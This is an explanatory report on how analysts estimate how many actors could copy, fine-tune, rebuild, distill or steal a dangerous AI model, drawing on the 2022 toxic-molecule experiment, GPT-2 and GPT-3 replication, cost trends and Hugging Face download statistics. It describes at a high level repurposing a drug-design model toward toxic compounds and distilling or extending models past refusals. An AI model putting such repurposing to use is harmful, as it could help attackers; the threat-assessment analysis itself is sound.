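# Estimating how many actors can reproduce a dangerous AI model, and how the estimate enters threat assessment

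## What is counted and why

When an AI model can help someone cause serious harm, governments and developers want to know how many others have the same capability or could get it. The right measures depend on whether one guarded laboratory has the capability or thousands of strangers do. The estimate goes into threat assessments, which are judgements, usually by a government, of who could and would do harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Nobody can count these people directly, so analysts start with something they can observe, such as a model's download count, and use a series of assumptions, some much better founded than others, to estimate the number of possible attackers.

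### The 2022 experiment

A well-known early case comes from drug discovery. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how its technology could be misused. The company, a small firm in North Carolina, uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, had a model that proposes new molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. For the talk, they changed it to favour toxic ones. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including several known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules that the company's software predicted would be even more toxic.

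Ekins and Urbina published a short commentary on the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist who works on biological threats, and Cédric Invernizzi, an arms control expert. They left out the working details. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez Laboratory reviewed the text before submission, and that the journal's editor and reviewers cut more from it after the authors had already censored it.

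In Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), Ekins addressed how many other people could do the same, saying that "anyone could do this anywhere in the world." The programme's host explained that a person would need basic coding skills and an ordinary laptop, and that the data are free online.

This is an estimate, although it contains no number. Ekins had not surveyed anybody. He had watched one quick, cheap run and inferred that a very large number of people could afford to do the same. But Urbina needed only an evening because he worked for a company that had already built the model and knew how to read its output. His evening is therefore poor evidence of how much effort a stranger starting from nothing would need. The commentary was more careful on this point than the interview. It raised the question of how many people had the relevant know-how and acknowledged having no answer.

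One of their critics, Chris von Csefalvay, agreed in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that the computation is easy, estimating that it would take a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. But he credited this knowledge to people who had worked in computational chemistry for drug design, a much smaller group than "anyone".

### Between a list of molecules and a weapon

Ekins and von Csefalvay were both referring to people who could produce a list. Most of the dispute since 2022 has been about how useful such a list is.

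Someone has to judge which of the 40,000 molecules on the list are as toxic as predicted. Urbina told Chemistry World that there would obviously be false positives, though he thought it a real possibility that something on the list was more potent than the worst agents known. Such predictions are least reliable for molecules unlike those the model learned from, and a molecule predicted to be deadlier than anything on record is likely to be unlike them. Nobody knows how many of the predictions are correct because, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins chose not to narrow the list by further computation or test any of the substances. The entries whose toxicity is beyond doubt are the known agents, which can be found without an AI model.

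Someone then has to make the substance. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, told Radiolab that there is "a long way between the idea and the production" of a weapon. She said that existing chemicals are hard enough to make, and that scientists who tried to make known ones slightly more harmful very often failed. When the host pictured the output as 40,000 recipes, she compared it instead to lists of ingredients for a cake, and agreed that only a very good chef could make the cake from one of them. Her evidence comes from past weapons programmes, which seem a better guide to this step than a computer run that never reached it. Chris Bassil, a medical researcher, argued similarly in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* that the obstacles that have kept AI from delivering miracle drugs, such as raw materials, manufacturing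 capacity and regulatory oversight, also stand in the way of new poisons.

Von Csefalvay went further, putting the likelihood of an AI-designed agent ever posing more than a theoretical threat at "very, very low". No model of the time could reliably predict whether a molecule was feasible and affordable to make, and a weapon requires many things besides toxicity. He also saw no need for new agents, because existing ones are lethal enough. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, likewise doubted in Chemistry World that more toxic designs would make a qualitative difference.

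Two terms from later debates about AI make this objection more precise. *Uplift* is how much the model raises an actor's chance of success. *Marginal risk* is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. In these terms, von Csefalvay and Kovac were saying that the uplift was close to zero, because a shortage of designs had never held anyone back. If they are right, the number of people who could repeat the computation hardly matters.

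The objection is stronger for an individual with a laptop than for a state. A government with chemists and laboratories could take the later steps, but it could already design agents long before 2022 and had the least to gain from the software. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that generating candidates so rapidly could still shorten the process. Von Csefalvay allowed that agents with certain other new properties would interest an attacker, but dismissed the worry because the models of 2022 did not help with them. That part of his case needs checking again with each generation of models.

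Finally, the word "anyone" does not distinguish people by intent. It includes Ekins, who told Radiolab that he lost sleep over the result and thought of stopping at once. It also includes everyone who designs drugs for a living, and von Csefalvay pointed out that the overwhelming majority of people who use such tools do so for benign purposes. The law also still applies. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals, can cover even molecules that are new to science, and Ekins (2024) noted in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* that they cover all the compounds in question.

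### Copies, access and further training

A trained AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without permission. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is *open-weight*. If the developer keeps them and lets customers send requests over the internet, the model is *closed*, and the developer can watch the requests, refuse some and cut a user off. The commentary leaned towards closed access. Scientific American reports its proposals: a waiting list on which users prove their credentials, and an online interface that could cap the number of molecules a user may generate.

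An *actor* is a person, group, company or state counted as one unit. A lone chemist and a national weapons programme with a thousand chemists each count as one actor, so it is worth asking what kinds of actors any total includes. An actor with a working copy of the weights is a *holder*.

To *reproduce* a dangerous model is to obtain the same capability, either by copying the model or by building an equivalent, so actors who don't hold a copy also matter. The 2022 case was entirely about building. The company's model was a commercial product under its own control, so a count of copies outside the firm's reach would have been near zero. Ekins, who was thinking of people who could assemble something similar from open-source parts, arrived at nearly everyone. Both answers are reasonable, because the first counts copies of the model and the second counts people able to build an equivalent.

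The same distinction limits what secrecy can do. When Ekins and his colleagues briefed White House staff in March 2022, the staff asked for the list of molecules. Ekins refused, as he told Radiolab, and the list stayed encrypted on an offline computer. This kept the list from spreading but did nothing to stop another team from generating its own.

A holder can also *extend* a model by training it further to add an ability or improve an existing one. In his 2024 talk, Ekins judged that general chat models could not predict what a molecule does in the body, but said that training on suitable data could solve the problem. So a model that is harmless at release may become harmful after some holders extend it, and an estimate based only on the original model will miss this.

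### Capability and intent

The habit of splitting a threat into what an actor can do and what it wants to do is much older than AI. The political scientist J. David Singer put it as a formula in 1958, in a paper on armaments and tension in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer's formula multiplies its two terms, so the product is zero if either term is zero. Under the formula, a friendly neighbour with a large army is no threat, and neither is a hostile group with no means. The formula describes perceived threat, and both terms are the observer's estimates, so a government can apply it correctly and still be wrong about the danger.

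Capability has tended to get more attention than intent, probably because armies and factories are easier to see. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"* (Saperstein, 1994) describes a long tradition of equations for how military capability grows between competing states. Modellers later tried to model how friendly or hostile nations were to each other, which they treated as equivalent to intent.

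Singer was writing about governments that were known to one another. With an AI model, most of the actors are unknown, and there may be very many of them. An analyst therefore has to estimate how many actors have the capability and how many of those also have the intent. Releasing a model's weights can raise the capability of a great many actors in a day, though it presumably does little to change their intentions.

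### From signal to harm

The analyst works through a chain of quantities, deriving each from the one before. The first is a *signal* that anyone can observe, most often download statistics. From the signal the analyst estimates the number of holders of the model, then adds those who could build an equivalent. Some of these are *capable actors*, who could carry out the harm in question with the model and their other resources. Some capable actors are *willing actors*, who would try. Each willing actor may make several attempts, or none if the police stop them first. Some attempts succeed and cause harm of varying size.

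Ekins's remark belongs near the start of the chain, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how little that settles. Suppose a million people could repeat the computation. Suppose that one in a thousand of them could also produce and use a working weapon, and that one in ten thousand of those would try. The expected number of willing actors is then

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

or roughly one chance in ten that there is any such person at all. Now make each of the two shares ten times larger. The expected number becomes 10. Nothing in the debate of 2022 would tell an analyst which pair of shares is nearer the truth, and the two results call for quite different policies.

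The second share must be the share of *capable* actors who would try. An analyst who borrows a figure for the general public assumes that people with the training to make a chemical weapon are as inclined to use one as everyone else, but they may be more or less inclined.

The chain does not measure how far ahead a rival is, so that needs a separate estimate. The rival is usually a known state or leading company, and the estimate is given in months rather than as a number of actors. The *lag* is the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. Analysts usually measure it against the *frontier*, the most capable models at a given date, and the result depends on whether they include unreleased models, which have no downloads to count. The lag also affects the number of holders when followers publish their weights. If they do so on reaching a dangerous capability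 a year after the leader, the leader's government has about a year before that number jumps.

Different audiences need different parts of this analysis. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know the marginal risk of doing so. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, can measure uplift but need someone else's estimate of how many people would benefit from it. Intelligence agencies want to know the capability and intent of particular states and groups, and who is ahead. Legislators want to know whether a restriction would still change anything once a capability has spread. The 2022 commentary drew several such audiences within months. Ekins lists a telephone call from the FBI and contacts with the White House science office, the National Security Council, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate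 export controls on chemical and biological materials. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American that regulation could be premature until someone had shown that the technology readily leads to weapons.

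## Ways to reproduce a model and what limits each

An actor that wants the capability of a dangerous model has five routes. It can download published weights, train those weights further, rebuild the model from published methods, train its own model on the original's outputs, or steal weights that the developer keeps private. A different shortage limits each route, and an analyst can use that shortage to decide which actors to count.

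### The five routes

*Copying* takes little more than an internet connection and disk space. BLOOM, an open-weight model that an international research collaboration released in 2022, fills 329 gigabytes. Running a model of that size is harder. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, 2022) estimates that running one copy of BLOOM on rented hardware cost about $240 a day, and that setting it up would take a very good computer science graduate up to three months. So bandwidth, hardware and some skill limit this route. The skill needed tends to fall with time, because somebody soon publishes software that makes a popular model easy to run.

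*Extending* a model means training a copy of it further, a process called fine-tuning. This usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, but good training examples are scarce. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in full in 2019, it reported that terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremist groups could fine-tune the model for misuse. A group that wants propaganda can train on its own writings, but one that wants help with laboratory work would need experimental records that few people have. The number of actors able to extend a model therefore depends heavily on the harm in question.

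*Rebuilding* means training an equivalent model from scratch. For a large general model, this takes a great deal of computing power and engineers who have done such work before. Specialised models can need far less computing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used for the general language model GPT-3 in the same year. Many more people could therefore rebuild a biological design tool than a leading chatbot.

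*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, and American developers have accused Chinese ones of doing it to their models. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens (word fragments) of GPT-4's output in early 2023, and that the later, comparable GPT-4.1 costs about 15 times less. At those prices, the cost of a billion tokens of training text fell from $120,000 to about $8,000. Access is harder to secure than money, since the seller can cap a customer's use or close the account. If the developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous questions, the outputs will also lack most of the dangerous answers, though a distiller may gain enough general ability to add the rest by extending its own model. The actors to count are those that can already train a decent model and can keep buying outputs without the seller stopping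 them.

*Theft* requires a way into the developer's systems or an employee willing to help. The candidates are intelligence services, the best criminal hackers and insiders. Successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet. Cottier left espionage and staff leaks out of his study because they did not seem to have mattered up to that point, but a single leak can make a model widely available. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted servers and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Once leaked weights circulate freely, the number of people who can copy them matters far more than the number who could have stolen them.

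To illustrate how widely the counts can differ, suppose a developer has spent $100 million training a general model. All the counts below are invented.

| Route | Scarce resource | Whom to count | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Access to guarded systems | Intelligence services, elite criminals, insiders | 5 |
| Rebuilding | Computing power and skilled staff | Developers with $100 million to spend | 10 |
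| Distillation | Lasting access to outputs | Developers with smaller budgets and a way to keep buying | 500 |
| Extending | Suitable data | Holders with the data and some training skill | 20,000 |
| Copying | Bandwidth and hardware | Anyone able to run the download | 2,000,000 |

Copying and extending are impossible while the weights stay private, so the total is about 500. If the developer or a thief publishes the weights, the total rises to about two million. Some actors appear in several rows, but removing the duplicates would hardly change either total, because in each case one route accounts for nearly all the actors. Misjudging the number of distillers by a factor of three would distort the estimate far less than not knowing that the weights have leaked.

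An actor who copies the model gets an exact copy, while one who rebuilds or distills it gets a similar model that may lack the capability the analyst is worried about.

### Who rebuilt GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released the largest version nine months later. Until then, an outsider who wanted it generally had to rebuild it, and OpenAI tried to keep track of who had done so.

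In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It explained in a footnote that it could not give a better count because these conversations required candid discussion of proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to approach inside an organisation. The figure is therefore a minimum, covering only groups that OpenAI had found and that were willing to talk. OpenAI did not say which of the four sizes these groups had matched, or how closely. It also noted in its timeline that the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters (individual learned numbers), more than five times as many as the version OpenAI was withholding. Some organisations could therefore clearly have rebuilt GPT-2, whether or not they had done so.

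*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, describes two student efforts to replicate the model. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish a replica but changed his mind after discussions with researchers. If he had not announced it, OpenAI might not have known to count him. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published their replica.

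Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling, estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training their replica cost about $50,000 of cloud computing. They concluded that "an overwhelming number of interested parties could replicate GPT-2." Ekins drew a similar conclusion from his laptop experiment, but theirs has somewhat better support because they were newcomers and had produced a finished model. However, they had help that not everyone could get. They took most of their code and training settings from Grover, a similar model by researchers in Seattle, Google donated the computing, and two co-authors from the university joined them. Their replica also only approximated the original. OpenAI had not disclosed how it filtered its training text, so the students guessed, though they reported similar scores on most of the datasets they tested.

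By November, OpenAI had stopped relying on secrecy. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that motivated actors could replicate the results even if the company never released the model, and OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 that month. After that, the number of actors who could reproduce GPT-2 no longer mattered, because anyone could copy it.

### Who could build a GPT-3 equivalent

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and far fewer people could afford to rebuild it. Cottier tried to find everyone who had rebuilt it. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was a text-predicting network that uses all its parameters for every token and its training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. He required a true replica to have the same design as GPT-3 and benchmark scores within 2% of GPT-3's.

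Seven months after GPT-3, DeepMind produced the first better model. Meta was the first to replicate GPT-3 successfully, after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried and failed. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that predated Meta's release. Their developers were pursuing their own research, and none had made the weights widely available. He was 85% confident that every publicly known builder was either a company with machine learning research and more than $10 million in capital, or a partnership that included one. He could not rule out secret projects.

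Computing power was the main obstacle, followed by skilled staff. Data and ideas were rarely obstacles, because data cost little by comparison and most of the ideas were public. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, and that Meta spent $6 million two years later. His 90% range for OpenAI was $15 million to $130 million, a nearly ninefold spread even for a famous model studied in retrospect.

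Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier thought that a team of four with two years of relevant experience between them could succeed with about $10 million for computing, because that budget would leave room for mistakes. With $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could succeed, because they would have to get almost everything right the first time. An analyst counting the actors with enough money therefore has to specify how good their engineers are.

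Cottier also found that leading laboratories such as DeepMind and Google were able to build a model like GPT-3 before they were interested in doing so, because they had not realized how useful it would be. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than any other factor to speed up imitation. A count of the actors that have built a model therefore partly measures how many thought it worth building, and it could rise quickly after a striking demonstration even if the cost stayed the same.

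Far more people could run such a model from copied weights than could build one. Cottier judged that once Meta and the BLOOM collaboration had made weights available, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a GPT-3-like model independently. His central estimate for BLOOM was 5,000 people, with a 90% range from 100 to 45,000. There were about ten builders of models with roughly the same capability that year.

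Anyone who wants GPT-3's abilities can now download an open model instead of building one. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately. According to Puri, several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, under a fifth of GPT-3's size, now rank above Anthropic's much later Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between rival models' answers.

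### Access and performance effects

Rebuilding has become cheaper as well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run at about $43,000 and said he could beat its score for about $73, using eight modern chips for three hours (quoted in Willison 2026). The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. The score is an average over 22 tests, so the cheaper model may not match GPT-2 in every respect. The $73 also excludes the work of the many people who found the savings, but they published their code, so others can use it for free.

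Pilz and colleagues give further examples of falling training costs. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of nearly four a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its training cost two years earlier, a factor of about three a year. Part of the fall comes from better chips, since the computing a dollar buys for machine learning has doubled about every two years, and the rest comes from better algorithms. Engineers competed to reach all these well-known targets at lower cost, so costs probably fall more slowly for capabilities that nobody is trying to reproduce.

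Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs, which occur together. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a better model. When a new capability first becomes possible, only the largest investors can reach it. A few years later a mid-sized company can, and eventually an individual may, but by then the largest investors have better models.

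The access effect is the more important of the two for estimating how many actors could do harm. If a given level of capability is enough to help with a weapon, every actor above that level counts, however far ahead the leader is. The leader's advantage helps only if its better models can defend against the weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues think this is plausible for cyberattacks, where a stronger model could detect a weaker one's attacks. They are less hopeful about toxic agents, because even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for an agent that a weaker model designed.

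The leader's advantage can also disappear. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has barely improved them since. When performance reaches a ceiling like this, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so the followers catch up.

The model has three simplifying assumptions: actors keep their spending constant, all of them benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms, and each uses only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the largest investors have raised their spending and may keep some of their advances private, which widens their lead over other actors. The third assumption fails whenever a developer publishes a model's weights, which cannot be undone.

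### A worked count

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to build today, ten actors have that much to spend, and the cost halves every year. Assume also that budgets stay the same and everyone has good engineers. To estimate how many actors will be able to build it later, an analyst has to assume how many have smaller budgets.

One simple assumption is that the number of actors doubles each time the budget halves. Then 20 actors have at least $50 million, 40 have at least $25 million, and so on. After *t* years the number able to build the capability is

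N(t) = 10 × 2^(αt)

where α describes how steeply the number of actors rises as budgets shrink. In this case α is 1. After four years the cost has fallen to $6.25 million and the count has risen to 160.

If the number of actors quadruples with each halving of the budget, α is 2 and the count after four years is 2,560. Budgets may also be clustered. Suppose there are ten actors with very large budgets, a thousand start-ups with $10 million each, and nobody in between. The count then stays at ten for three years before jumping to 1,010.

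| Year | Cost ($ million) | Doubling (α = 1) | Quadrupling (α = 2) | Clumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 40 | 160 | 10 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 80 | 640 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 160 | 2,560 | 1,010 |

All three distributions fit the ten able actors an observer sees today. Four years later, the highest projected count is 16 times the lowest. Watching the count for a year or two would help distinguish doubling from quadrupling, but in the clumped case it would suggest that nothing was happening.

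The estimate also depends on how fast costs fall. If they drop by a factor of 2.5 a year, as they did for GPT-2, the count after four years is about 390 with doubling and about 15,000 with quadrupling. Two reasonable-looking changes to the assumptions therefore raise the estimate from 160 to 15,000.

There is little evidence on which value of α is right. Cottier used a rule of thumb that a threefold fall in cost brings in about ten times as many actors, which corresponds to an α of about 2.1. Roughly ten actors had built GPT-3-like models by August 2022, and from this he projected about 100 more within two years. He then cut the projection to 20 because skilled staff were scarce, an adjustment he described as intuitive. A calculation from budgets alone can therefore greatly overestimate how many actors could rebuild a model, even when the distribution of money is right.

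The same example shows the performance effect. In year four, each of the ten giants can still spend $100 million, which now buys training that would have cost $1.6 billion in year zero. An actor with $6.25 million has just reached the level the giants had in year zero, so it is four years behind. If nobody's budget changes, that lag will stay the same even as the number of actors that can build the original capability keeps growing.

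### Small models

Training costs limit people who rebuild a model. People who download a finished model instead have to pay for the hardware to run it, and that cost has fallen because smaller models have become more capable. Puri, a researcher at the American policy research organisation RAND, studied more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. He estimated how large a model had to be to reach a given average score on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. For a score of 35%, the size needed fell about tenfold in a year. He used the 25th percentile of size among models that reached the score, rather than the smallest model, to avoid relying on a few exceptional ones.

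Puri points out that developers may tune models to do well on such tests without making them more useful. A score of 35% is also modest, although the best on the leaderboard was only 52%. The newest model in his comparison of Meta's Llama family dates from late 2024, so the results probably describe the period up to early 2025 and understate what small models can do now.

Puri then estimated the hardware that an attacker would need for campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, deepfakes and deceptive email. He took the scale of each campaign from a past case, broke the campaign down into texts, images and recordings, and measured the computing needed to produce each item with models of under 30 billion parameters. Most of the campaigns could run on one older data-centre chip or one high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand,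 would be enough for all the campaigns, even at the highest estimates.

These results are about hardware, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough for the campaigns he simulated. As some evidence for persuasion, he cites a 2025 experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Lack of hardware therefore probably prevents very few people from using such models for fraud and propaganda. Owning the hardware is also weak evidence that someone is a threat, since ordinary jobs such as transcribing calls or predicting protein structures took more computing than any of the simulated campaigns. For harms that need a much stronger model, the number of people who can run a copy still depends on how soon a small model becomes capable enough.

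## What download counts show

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the most visible sign of how many actors have copied them is the download count. Hugging Face, the main site for open-weight models, shows this count on each model's page. If a model has a million downloads, the number of people with a copy could be a few thousand or more than a million.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

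Each model on Hugging Face has its own folder of files, called a repository. The weights of a large model may fill dozens of files, often in several formats. If the site counted every file, one person fetching one model could register as fifty downloads. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site avoids this by counting only requests for certain "query files". The usual one is config.json, a short file that describes the model's design and that software normally reads before it loads the weights.

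The server adds one to a model's download total each time a user's program requests a query file. It counts both GET requests, which retrieve the file itself, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only details such as the file's size. Programs can use HEAD requests to check whether an existing copy is up to date. The total can therefore rise without anyone receiving any weights.

Hugging Face counts downloads differently for some formats. For GGUF, a format for running compressed models on personal computers, it counts every file as a download. A repository may offer the same model at several levels of compression, so a person who copies the whole repository adds several downloads, although Hugging Face says most people take a single file. Downloads can also go uncounted. In a forum thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer complained that users' downloads were not registering.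 The developer then added a dummy configuration file unrelated to the model, and requests for that file did register.

Hugging Face counts all the files that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Its rules for models include no such grouping.

The all-time totals can also fall, though they should only rise. In June 2026 a programmer who recorded them daily reported in another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), that the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, had fallen by 10.4% in five days, from 6,692,783 to 5,999,035. Hugging Face's staff replied that they knew about the issue and were working on it. An error of 10% is small compared with the others in this section, but it can badly distort a chart of daily downloads.

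### What inflates and deflates the figure

Much of the overcounting comes from automated software. Programmers set up servers that rebuild and test their programs after every change, and each test may download a model again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a tiny model that hardly anyone now uses for anything else. Bots also add to the count, as do people who download the same model repeatedly, for instance onto a newly rented cloud machine each morning. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) says that this inflation is worst for small models.

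Download counts miss other copies. Cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models and supply customers from those. People can download from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, or pass the files to each other privately. A company may also download a model once and run it for thousands of employees. The company is one holder, so counting one download is accurate for holders but far too low for people with access.

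Some downloads of a model are counted under another name because volunteers and small companies compress popular models and publish the results in their own repositories. Longpre and colleagues found that one such group, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any original developer. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. An analyst who checks only the developer's own page would miss downloads of these repackaged copies.

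### How researchers correct the count

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to internal data and counted at most one download per user per day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the site, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

Even if downloads are counted only once a day, a test that runs every night still adds 365 a year. The researchers therefore added a rolling one-year window, which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They reasoned that most downloads of older models come from outdated software, since better models usually appear within a year. The window works well for measuring popularity, but it is less suited to estimating danger because it leaves out everyone who obtains a model after its first year, when a dangerous model could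 still help someone cause serious harm.

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading language models. Hugging Face gave them past download figures for six leading developers up to July 2025, and after that they recorded the public totals every day. They removed from the earlier figures any day on which a model's downloads were far outside its normal range. This catches a sudden burst from a faulty script but not a server that fetches the model a thousand times every day.

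Such choices can change the result a great deal. Using public figures, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) reported more than 750 million downloads in 2025 of small models from Qwen2.5, one generation of Alibaba's Qwen family. Lambert and Brand put total downloads of the entire family at 325 million as of September 2025. Adding three months at their December rate of 87.5 million a month would give about 590 million, still well below the 750 million reported for only part of the family.

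Lambert and Brand nevertheless defend download counts because they found a strong correlation between downloads and all the other usage data they could get. One source was OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Chinese models' share of the open-model text it handled rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. During that period, in the summer of 2025, Chinese models also overtook American ones in total downloads. The two measures don't fully agree, since Qwen leads in downloads and DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues also considered OpenRouter's users and models too limited to be a reliable guide.

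The correlation supports using downloads to compare models or follow a trend, but it does not help convert downloads into a number of holders. Rankings and trends would look the same whether every model had five downloads per holder or fifty.

### From a million downloads to a number of holders

Suppose Hugging Face has recorded one million downloads of a model. To estimate the number of holders, an analyst needs three further quantities. The first, *s*, is the share of downloads that are genuine, meaning that an actor took a copy to use, rather than a test, bot or version check triggering the counter. The second, *r*, is the number of genuine downloads per holder. The third, *e*, is the number of holders who got the model elsewhere for each holder who got it from this page. Then

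holders = 1,000,000 × s ÷ r × (1 + e)

The values below are guesses, because no one has published measurements of these quantities for a typical model. The last column shows how much the answer changes when one guess varies and the other two stay at their middle values.

| Assumption | Few holders | Middle | Many holders | Range if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine share of downloads (s) | 5% | 30% | 80% | 20,000 to 320,000 |
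| Genuine downloads per holder (r) | 20 | 5 | 2 | 30,000 to 300,000 |
| Holders elsewhere per holder here (e) | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 72,000 to 300,000 |
| **Holders** | **3,000** | **120,000** | **2,000,000** | |

The calculation also assumes that everyone who took a copy kept it and can run it. This is doubtful for very large models.

The total reaches 3,000 or two million only if all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. If each range also has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range is about 11,000 to 540,000, still a factor of nearly 50.

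The genuine share contributes the most uncertainty, roughly half of the combined total (measured as variance on the logarithmic scale). It alone can change the estimate 16-fold, compared with tenfold for repeated downloads and about fourfold for copies from elsewhere. An analyst can narrow its range a little by considering the model. The share is probably near 5% for a small model that programmers use in tests, but it may be much higher for a huge new model, which is too slow and expensive for most tests.

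The developer is better placed than an outside analyst to interpret download counts. According to a reply in the forum thread about falling totals, Hugging Face offers some paying organisations a record of individual requests for their own models. This record could show how many requests came from the same few servers, but not how many people got the model elsewhere.

### Derivatives and who extends a model

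A download does not show what the holder does with the model afterward. The best public signal of who extends a model is its derivatives, which are published models made by altering it. Anyone who uploads a derivative had the original weights and managed to change them, and each derivative appears under an account name, so analysts can count the accounts.

Uploaders can label a derivative with the name of the model it came from. Lambert and Brand used these labels to count new derivatives each month, leaving out repackaged copies and anything with five downloads or fewer. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while that of Meta's Llama family fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. An analyst who monitored only American models would now miss most of this activity. The counts also contain errors, such as a false peak in June 2024 caused by spam uploads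 that passed the filter.

The more serious gap is that people can extend a model without publishing the result, and someone preparing an attack has good reason not to publish. The number of accounts that have published derivatives is therefore closer to a minimum count of the actors who can extend a model than to an estimate of how many would use it for harm.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to predict how many derivatives a model will have. They borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers collect citations:

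c(t) = m × [exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1]

Here c(t) is the number of fine-tuned derivatives t months after release. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The *immediacy*, μ, sets how soon interest peaks, and the *longevity*, σ, sets how slowly it fades. The *relative fitness*, λ, reflects how attractive the model is compared with others. The constant m sets the scale, and the researchers fixed it at 1.

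For a hypothetical model with λ = 7, μ = 1.79 and σ = 1, the formula gives 32 derivatives after six months, about 200 after a year and about 610 after two years, and the total eventually levels off near 1,100. If λ is 8 instead, the count after six months is 54 but the final total is almost 3,000, so a modest difference in the early data can greatly change the forecast.

Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve fits most models reasonably well. But some fitted values are implausible. One small Qwen model has a fitted λ of about 21, which implies that it will eventually have 1.7 billion derivatives. The fitting procedure failed for several popular Llama models. The formula seems more useful for describing past growth than for predicting the final number of derivatives.

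Downloads fit the formula less well. Hugging Face publishes current totals without their history, so the researchers recorded the totals themselves, starting in September 2024. For older models, they lacked data from the early months, when the curve is most informative. The download curves also varied widely in shape. Automated requests probably worsen the fit, because the formula describes interest that fades over time, while a test server keeps downloading a model until someone changes its settings.

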